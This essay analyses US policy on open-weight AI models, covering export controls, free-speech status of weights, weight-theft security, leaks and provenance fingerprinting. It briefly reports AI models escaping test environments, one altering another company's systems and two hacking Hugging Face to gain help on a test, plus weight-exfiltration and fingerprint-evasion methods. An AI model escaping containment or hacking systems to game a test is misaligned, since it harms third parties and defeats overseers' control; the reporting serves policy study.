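Industry replied on 24 July with an open letter. Its first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI joined the same day, and Microsoft eventually closed the list with more than 270 signatories.

The letter's signatories argue that American leadership depends on AI spreading throughout the economy, and that open weights help by lowering costs and freeing customers from dependence on one supplier. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models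 would create single points of failure. On distillation, they want targeted measures against unlawful conduct and no sweeping restrictions on the technique.

The point about defenders is fairly convincing for software, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, and that wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell chips. Several other signatories rent out servers for running these models.

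The dispute was partly about investment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from paying to develop the next frontier model. The International Center for Law & Economics answered that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models. Ball's concern about incentives is reasonable, because a model that loses its price advantage within three months has little time to earn back its cost. But a subsidy or better protection against distillation would address this more directly than an export control.

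The administration's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to the industry campaign. If the review does exclude them, American officials are skipping the models that a developer can't withdraw after release.

### Where a control could still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls can still work only if applied at the right points. The last good point to control the file itself is just before upload. After that, a government can act only on what else users need, such as a website to download the file from, servers to run it on or skilled help. This leaves roughly four policies.

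The government could keep the exemption as it is. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so a US restriction on publication would mainly bind US developers, who are behind in open models. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on Washington to make safer American open models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. The objection to keeping the exemption is that each release is permanent, while the company that decides on it bears little of any resulting harm. The UK AI Security Institute describes the growing hacking capabilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of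 misuse".

A second policy is to test models before release. MacCarthy points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped a badly configured test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same tests. Moonshot's releases show there is time for testing. K3's weights were due 11 days after the service opened, and K3.1 Pro's followed after 12. The joint British and American assessment of K3 came out within that window, although the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

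Critics object that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy describes an experiment in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though the answer may not have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. That comparison is weak, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account. A better reply is that officials can remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for the dangerous task before testing it, to measure the worst that a recipient could do with the file.

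Testing achieves little if the developer may publish the model whatever the result. The third policy is to require a licence for publishing models above some level of dangerous ability. Of the four policies, only this one closes the gap between the bank and the public website. The level would have to rise as stronger models are published, since stopping an American company from publishing something weaker than a Chinese model that anyone can download has no benefit. If the government required a licence only for models more dangerous than the best one already published, Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model in early December 2026, would have been well below that level on general ability.

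Such a rule would prevent almost nothing, because the companies that raise the level are Chinese and only Beijing can make them ask permission. It would also place very little burden on American open developers at present. Beijing's draft already contains a filing step that could serve the purpose, so an agreement between the two governments would probably do more than an American rule alone. MacCarthy also favours cooperation with China, and thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model had to pass a review before entering the American market.

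The fourth policy is to act after release, against those who host the model or help others use it. MacCarthy argues that even bad actors would have to get an outlawed model from a platform like Hugging Face, or run it on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng for the opposite view, that weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

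Peng is right about the file, since Mistral has already shown that a developer can distribute a model with no central host. MacCarthy's case is stronger when applied to servers, at least for very large models. A small criminal group would probably have to rent the kind of server that Kimi K3 needs, and the owner could refuse. But the same group could run a small model on a laptop, and a state has its own servers. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. That favours acting on the servers rather than the file.

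US law already requires Americans to get a licence before supporting the military intelligence services of China, Russia and some other countries, even if they send nothing covered by the EAR. An American engineer who adapted even a published model for such a service without a licence could therefore break the law. The rule cannot stop Chinese engineers from doing the same work.

### Whether weights are speech

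A licence requirement for publishing weights would face a challenge in court. A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American judges presume to be unconstitutional. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the US government controlled strong encryption software much as it controlled weapons.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion and faced neither a firm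 time limit nor adequate court review. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

That ruling is no longer binding. The court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the panel decided.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter that contained code but required a licence for the electronic version. A trial judge sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that source code mainly makes a computer do something. In April 2000 the appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts must consider what the code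 does, and that national security can justify regulating it. It then sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were justified, because they had just changed.

Junger's case therefore supports some protection for source code, but less than a newspaper article would get. Neither case was about a file that no human can read. Rozenshtein (2024) relies on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function primarily as instructions for a machine.

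Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights would be lawful even if the weights had some expressive content. The limit would concern what the weights do, and courts have repeatedly upheld such rules for source code. In 2001, for example, an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it.

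A developer might argue that a model's replies are the developer's own speech and that the weights are its means of speaking. Salib (2024) rejects the first claim because developers design a chatbot to produce almost any text, including ideas they have never considered, whereas a video game has a message. He accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection against rules that burden speech indirectly by regulating the tools people use for it. This protection could matter for weights, since millions of people write with language models. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, although these are not themselves speech.

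Others put more emphasis on free speech. An article in Lawfare accepts that governments can regulate AI systems, but argues that lawmakers must pay closer attention to exactly what they regulate if their rules are to survive America's strict free speech protections. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) contends that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. Research practice gives these arguments some support. Researchers publish weights alongside their papers so that others can check the results, and some study the weights directly to find out how a model represents ideas. A ban on sharing weights would interfere with these researchers' scientific communication much as the encryption rules interfered with Bernstein's.

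The sceptics have the better argument about the weights themselves, since people rarely download a model to learn its developer's views. But a court would probably still look closely at a ban on publishing them, and the government's purpose would matter a great deal. A rule based on a model's demonstrated ability in hacking or weapons design would be much easier to defend than one meant to protect American companies from cheaper competitors.

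This applies to Chinese models too, because Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda, including the magazine *Peking Review*, until the addressee asked for it. The government would cite the Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned. The Court's main reason was the data that the app collected on Americans. A downloaded model that runs on an American company's own server sends no data to Beijing, so that reasoning would not easily apply.

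In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless, so that lawmakers can act before the courts settle the question. The usual model for such protections is a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship in Maryland. The ruling required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the First Amendment did not protect it.

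In US export licensing, by contrast, the applicant has to persuade the officials, and Congress has exempted most of their decisions from ordinary judicial review, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. If BIS applied the 2025 procedure and its presumption of denial unchanged to publication, it would repeat most of the faults the judges found in Bernstein's case.

A system with the film case's safeguards might give officials 30 days to test a model. They would then have to allow the release or ask a judge to stop it, in which case they would have to prove that it would do serious harm beyond what models already public can do. The judge would also need a deadline, and a closed hearing for evidence that might help an attacker. The main drawback would be a month's delay for every model tested, which matters when open models trail closed ones by only a few months. The safeguards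 would also make the system slower in an emergency than the letter to Anthropic was.

The First Amendment is much less of an obstacle to requiring a licence for a private sale of weights to a single recipient, such as a bank, than for publishing them. The government therefore has the least legal power over the releases that spread weights furthest.

### Removing hacking material before release

Moonshot tried to make the weights themselves less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

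The method differs from the usual safeguards, which teach a model to refuse requests that it could fulfil. Further training can undo those refusals, and K3's safeguards were already weak, since they did not stop it from attempting attacks during the official assessment. Adding knowledge that a model never acquired takes more skill and computing power than removing a refusal, because whoever downloads the weights has to find the missing material and train the model on it. A state or a competent criminal group could still manage this. Much of the material is public, and a user could also give the model the relevant documents along with the request.

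The reduction is modest. The filtered model is still far better at hacking than K3 was three months earlier, probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers are paying for. If scores had risen steadily between the two releases, the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up would equal about 16 days of progress. The cut looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% of the test to 19%. This matters more for attacks that need several steps in a row. If each of five steps failed independently at these rates, the chance of completing all five would fall from about 61% to 35%.

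Moonshot did the filtering itself, so no government had to decide whether the weights were speech or where to set a threshold. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends combining technical safeguards, new standards and preparation by society. The new standards could include filtering, and a government could encourage it by reviewing filtered models faster.

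Filtering also complicates any exemption for closed models that are no better than open ones. K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on general tests partly because Moonshot's filtering left its general abilities intact, but it may not be an equal substitute for a buyer who wants Fable 5.1's weights for hacking. The case for controlling unfiltered closed models will therefore last longer as open developers get better at filtering.

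## Theft and leaks

A licence rule only restrains developers who apply before sending weights abroad, so it does not stop theft. If a foreign intelligence service can copy a model from the developer's own servers, refusing that country's companies a licence delays them by no more than the time the theft takes. In the earlier example, security that lengthened the theft from three months to six would double the delay from two months to four. The delay would grow by two months rather than three because using a published model would then be faster than theft.

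Governments can try to prevent theft and leaks by making security a condition of holding or hosting weights. They then have to decide how secure a site must be and which attackers it must be able to keep out.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 kinds of attack, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to an armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and defined five security levels, each being the protection needed to stop the matching group.

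| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Resources for one operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

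RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed more about the strongest. Many of the experts who worked in national security said that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write out requirements for level 5, the top of the scale, says only that the site it describes "could plausibly thwart" such attackers.

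An inspector has to judge a site's security level rather than measure it. RAND assigned protective measures to levels through rounds of discussion with experts. It warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect against the others, so a data centre with excellent network defences but careless hiring would not be at level 3.

Attackers also improve, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to help less well-funded attackers in particular. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their constraints and hacked into Hugging Face by themselves. They were looking for information that would help them on a test, and there is no sign that they took any closed model's weights. But if software can do work that used to take a team of experts, an attacker with $10,000 may be able to do what RAND thought would cost far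 more. Defences that met level 3 in 2024 may then no longer meet it.

### What companies and governments have reported

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of scope, so the controls covered only part of RAND's level 3. In August 2025 xAI, which makes Grok, wrote that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security in line with level 2 for models with certain dangerous abilities, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These recommendations are targets that the company may or may not have met.

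None of these statements puts a company at level 4 or 5, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that companies' actual levels are not publicly stated anywhere. Nevo, who led the RAND study, wants a national effort to reach level 5, which would make little sense if the leading companies had already reached it.

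Governments have mostly published plans and requirements. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence work. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty does not depend on a transfer, so it can apply to weights that never leave the developer's own servers, but "adequate" is open to wide interpretation. SB 53, a California law of September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of protection.

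### A cap on outgoing data

The large size of model weights makes them easier to protect from theft. A chatbot's answers are very small by comparison, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights without cutting off its customers.

The 2-terabyte file used as an example earlier contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes:

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁸ = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

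| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 10 gigabytes per day in total | 200 days |

These times are for a thief who uses the whole connection, which would leave no bandwidth for customers and be easy to notice. A thief who tried to hide in ordinary traffic by using a hundredth of a 100-megabit connection would need about 185 days.

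The cap still lets a developer serve many text users. A token takes up about four bytes as text, so a user who receives 50 tokens a second needs 1,600 bits per second, and 100 megabits per second could serve about 62,000 such users at once. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language compresses extremely well while weights generally don't, so a developer who compresses the answers can set a lower cap. If compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, 10 megabits per second would serve the same number of users, and stealing the weights would take two and a half weeks. A service that sends images or video would need much more capacity.

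A limit on the total data leaving a data centre is stricter than a limit on transfer speed. The same paper notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. That is 0.5% of the example file. With an allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole file would take more than six months, and by then an equally good model would probably be free to download, at least for general use. The allowance covers about 2.5 billion tokens of uncompressed text a day, enough for a limited number of customers but not for hundreds of millions.

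Anthropic limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts such limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, but warns that thieves can compress the weights before sending them. Making the file four times smaller, perhaps with some loss of quality, would cut a 44-hour transfer to 11 hours.

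The cap only slows a theft, so it helps only if someone intervenes before the copy is complete. A copy that started at 6 pm on a Friday would be complete by 2 pm on Sunday, before the office reopened. The cap also doesn't stop an employee who walks out with a drive, or an administrator who has the authority to raise the limit. It has to leave open the fast links that developers regularly use to move weights between data centres. According to the FAR.AI talk, some weights are also still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, outside any data centre.

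The cap doesn't protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that methods and design knowledge aren't stored in one file, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. The cap doesn't stop distillation either, because distillation uses answers that the developer intends to send.

### Two leaks of weights

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked for good.

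In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta had screened its applicants but could not control how they stored their copies, so one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to make the weights public. Meta published the next generation openly that July, so the leak gave the public access to Meta's models about four and a half months early.

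In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was a quantised copy of an older Mistral model and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer. This is the case RAND calls arguable, since Mistral already had better models by then.

In both cases the weights apparently leaked through people who had received them with permission or worked for someone who had. A licensing authority could therefore have set conditions for a named recipient. But both models were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the 2025 US rule would not have covered them.

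### Linwei Ding and Google's infrastructure secrets

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges do not show that he took model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own company.

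The authorities arrested him in March 2024, almost two years after the uploads began. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer had told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

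On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out half of the verdict against Ding (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He rejected the espionage counts, which require proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and upheld the trade secret counts, which carried up to ten years in prison each. He found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one year less a day. Ding is appealing.

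In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities that it linked to the theft. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Ding's company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with it. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets, so Washington could use it against a company that received stolen weights. A Chinese company that had obtained a leading model for free might accept losing American investors, especially if the US Treasury's outbound rules already kept them away.

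The case is poor evidence about how well companies guard weights, because documents about chips are small and many engineers need to read them. But the case shows how long an insider can go on copying, even at a company with Google's resources.

### Suspected thefts and other breaches

As of early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026. Several other incidents are easily mistaken for such a theft.

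Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos in 2026, partly by using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The report, which draws on Bloomberg, describes use of the model but does not establish that anyone copied its weights. In February prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and one engineer's husband with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's phones (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026)). In September US agencies described distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)).

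In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, posted what they called the first of 772 pieces of an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. The claim is unverified, but would be far more serious if true. The stated total of 7.72 terabytes is plausible for a model of that size at roughly half a byte per parameter, but a hoaxer could have calculated it too. The user says the model's codename had already appeared in a leak of Anthropic's source code in March 2026, so knowing it proves little. A single piece is about 0.13% of the file and can't run as a model.

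The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a victim may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its staff and board in April but not the public, which learned of the breach from the press a year later. Even SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury.

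### Security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its 2025 rule partly around security. It wrote that advanced models could bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the security conditions applied to places outside the United States where companies stored advanced models or built large clusters of chips.

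The licence exception for companies from favoured countries depended on security conditions. So did advance approval to import large numbers of chips, which required an operator to adopt what Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* calls "significant physical and cyber security controls". BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with three paragraphs of the detailed conditions, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. BIS had stopped enforcing the rule by then, so nobody found out whether the sites could meet the conditions.

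The design had a large gap, because the rule would have protected weights less well in the United States than in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi. A developer that kept its weights on its own servers in California was not exporting them, so the entry for weights set no security conditions for that site, even though it held the original. The entry also set none for an American company that licensed a copy for use in Ohio.

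Since then the US government has attached some security conditions to chips instead. When the Commerce Department approved Nvidia processors for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it made both companies meet strict security and reporting requirements. These also help protect the model weights used on those chips. Such conditions apply only to buyers who need a licence for chips, and they also leave out data centres in the United States.

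### Whether licensing stops only honest buyers

Critics can fairly argue that, unless the weights are also secured, a licence system restrains only people who are willing to comply with it. DTEX (2026), a security company with an interest in the matter, argues that insider risk persists despite export controls wherever people with legitimate access also have outside affiliations or commercial incentives. Licensing is even less of a constraint on a state that can mount a level 5 operation, since it could try to steal the weights regardless of who holds a licence.

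But refusing licences also keeps down the number of places to steal from. Suppose that each holder of a model has a 5% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. With one holder, the risk is 5%. With ten, it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the government licensed only half of the ten applicants, the risk would fall to about 23%. It would fall to about 22% if the government licensed all ten on condition that each halved its own risk. Security conditions can therefore reduce the risk roughly as much as refusing half the applicants, and the developer keeps its customers. In practice the risks are not independent, since a capable thief looks for the weakest site, so a minimum standard for every holder is more valuable than an excellent standard for a few.

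The two leaks of weights support the argument that licensing deters partners from being careless. A bank that could lose its licence and future upgrades has more reason to watch who can access the weights than a researcher with a free copy of LLaMA had. Licence conditions need to be backed by inspections, or at least by logs that the developer can read, because a partner that never expects to be checked has little to fear from breaking them.

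The criminal law is the main deterrent for insiders. Since the repeal of ECCN 4E091, prosecutors would have to rely mainly on trade secret law. A control list entry would strengthen the deterrent, because wilfully breaking US export rules carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for one count of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knowingly sent controlled weights abroad without a licence, or tried to, but not that the defendant intended to help a foreign government, the point on which the espionage case against Ding failed. Long sentences do little, though, to deter an agent who plans to leave the country before the theft is discovered.

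The critics are therefore right about capable states but too pessimistic about everyone else. The larger weakness of export licensing is that it doesn't protect the developer's original copy of the weights. If a government wants refusing a licence to a foreign buyer to have much effect, it also has to set a minimum security standard for domestic developers, as the EU has loosely done.

The regulator would also have to choose a level that companies can meet. Requiring level 5 today would probably amount to a ban on holding the weights. It could instead require level 3 of a licensee such as the Brazilian bank, and relax the condition once anyone could freely download a model that was as capable both in general and at hacking.

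## How a breach would be detected and proved

To penalise someone for an unlicensed transfer of weights, US officials must show that the file was a controlled item, that a particular person or company sent it, that it reached a foreign country or a foreign national, and that no licence covered it. For a criminal conviction, they must also prove that the sender acted wilfully. Few such transfers break US law now, because BIS repealed its entry for closed weights in November 2026. Sending closed weights to Iran or to Chinese military intelligence without a licence is still illegal.

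### Following one file

Suppose BIS restored a licence requirement like the one of 2025, and an American developer then sold a copy of a 2-terabyte closed model to a trading company in Singapore for $40 million without applying for a licence. The trading company passed the file to a start-up in Shenzhen, which fine-tuned the model and sold access to it under a new name.

At first, only the developer can know that anything is wrong. It counts its own training operations and decides whether the model needs a licence, as Chinese developers do under the October draft. If it miscounts or lies, BIS never receives an application. Some of its engineers may know that the count is wrong, and paying them to report it is probably the cheapest way to detect a breach. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025) describes a Senate committee's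 proposal to reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips to foreign adversaries. Congress could also reward people who report illegal exports of weights.

Customs checks are unlikely to detect model weights sent abroad electronically. American exporters have to declare most valuable physical shipments, and a customs officer can open a crate and compare the contents with the paperwork. Electronic transfers are exempt from this duty, so officers have no declaration to check and no shipment to inspect. A stocktake at the developer would not reveal the transfer either, because the developer would still have its own copy.

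The cloud company that hosts the file can see that 2 terabytes went to Singapore. If the file is encrypted, the company can't tell whether it contains model weights, a film archive or a routine backup. The host might still ask who owns the trading company, but the customer checks in BIS's November rule cover who uses chips, not which files cross the border.

The trading company's bank sees a $40 million payment for "software services". The Treasury and BIS have asked banks since 2022 to report payments that look like export evasion, and a new firm with hidden owners and one very large purchase fits the description. The bank sees nothing if the buyer pays in shares, or if a developer sends the weights to its own foreign subsidiary.

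An intelligence service might intercept the start-up's messages or recruit one of its staff. These methods are the best hope of catching a military user, who would never show the model to outsiders. But the service may not want to explain in court how it got its information, so the information is often more useful for starting an investigation than for proving a breach.

Outside researchers get their chance only when the start-up begins to sell access. By then the copy may be months old.

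### Records that would help

The EAR already require exporters to keep records of their exports for five years. A regulator could add records designed for weights:

- a register of every copy, with its location, its custodian, and the dates on which someone made and deleted it
- logs of who opened the file and how much data left the servers that hold it
- signed statements from each host about who controls the site and which machines hold the weights
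- the training records behind the developer's count of operations.

The register could identify each copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Matching hashes would prove that two files are identical, but any change to a file changes its hash, so a hash cannot link a fine-tuned or quantised copy to the original.

These records are most useful when an inspector compares them. A site allowed to send out 10 gigabytes a day should send no more than 300 gigabytes in a 30-day month. If the network logs show 2.3 terabytes and the register shows no new copy, the developer must explain the other 2 terabytes. If an employee copied the weights to a portable drive, the copying would go unrecorded unless the servers also logged local copying.

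Heavier duties could also backfire. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, argues that broad restrictions may weaken companies' incentive to comply and "reduce visibility into where models are actually going". The risk is real with foreign customers, who can switch to an open-weight model that nobody tracks. It is smaller with the leading American developers, which have few places to relocate.

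### Testing where a model came from

Model fingerprinting uses traces of a model's history in its weights to test whether it derives from another model. These traces are harder to remove than a chip's serial number, which a smuggler can scratch off.

A model's weights normally start as random numbers, so two developers who start separately have unrelated ones. Training changes the numbers but leaves some trace of their starting values. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test that uses these traces to check whether two models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of internal units in an arbitrary order. If one model descends from another, the 500th unit in a layer of the first usually resembles the 500th unit in the same layer of the second. If the models are unrelated, the closest match could be at any position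 in the layer. The test calculates how likely the observed agreement would be by chance.

The researchers tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. It found all 69 related pairs, with probabilities of chance agreement too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

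Someone who knows about the test can defeat the simple version by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two parts of each layer that have to be shuffled together. It still identified a related model after they had retrained whole sections of single layers from scratch, and it could trace a smaller model's layers to the larger model they came from.

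Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured behaviour inside the model. They fed it 200 short texts and recorded how strongly each layer changed the model's internal representation of the text, and how far that representation had moved from its starting point. They compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5, the method classified every pair correctly.

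Three earlier methods, tested on the same pairs, wrongly matched between 71% and 100% of the unrelated models, apparently because models trained on similar data come to represent text in similar ways. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since a higher threshold would have helped at least one of the methods. But a defendant's lawyer would certainly raise the comparison, and a court would need to know which test an expert had used.

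Zero errors in 672 pairs is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an agency that screened 10,000 public models against one stolen model might accuse as many as 45 innocent developers. The uncertainty is larger still, because the pairs share the same few models, none with more than about 14 billion parameters. The test is therefore much better suited to checking a model already under suspicion than to searching many models for suspects.

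Tang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test by training a model to lower its similarity score. The score fell almost to its minimum on the texts that the attacker used, but stayed above the threshold on the owner's secret texts. Stronger attempts mostly damaged the model. A regulator could therefore ask a developer to deposit a fingerprint and a sealed set of test texts when it applies for a licence. The fingerprint is under a third of a megabyte, so officials would not have to hold the weights.

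### When the suspect won't open the file

Both tests need access to the suspect model's internals, which the start-up in Shenzhen would be unlikely to offer. Researchers can examine open-weight models without the developer's permission. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (July 2025) compared how widely the weights vary in different layers and found signs that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which Huawei denied. Anyone could download both models and check, but no authority was responsible for settling the dispute.

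*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only queries to the suspect model. Models remember recent training texts slightly better than older ones. If the suspect model predicts the later texts in the developer's training run better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from that run. Because developers shuffle their data, an unrelated model should show no such pattern, and the researchers can calculate the exact chance of a false match.

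Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, the probability of getting the result by chance was around one in 100 million or lower. The three models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The developer has to supply the order of its training data, which it may consider a trade secret, but the researchers suggest that it could disclose only the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test can take millions of tokens of questions, and a suspicious operator could block the account sending them.

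Distillation needs a different kind of test because the student model has its own weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count it as unrelated to its teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026; one author works at OpenAI) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself to see which candidate teacher's answers it has become more likely to produce. The researchers distilled 19 students from three known teachers, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates almost every time.

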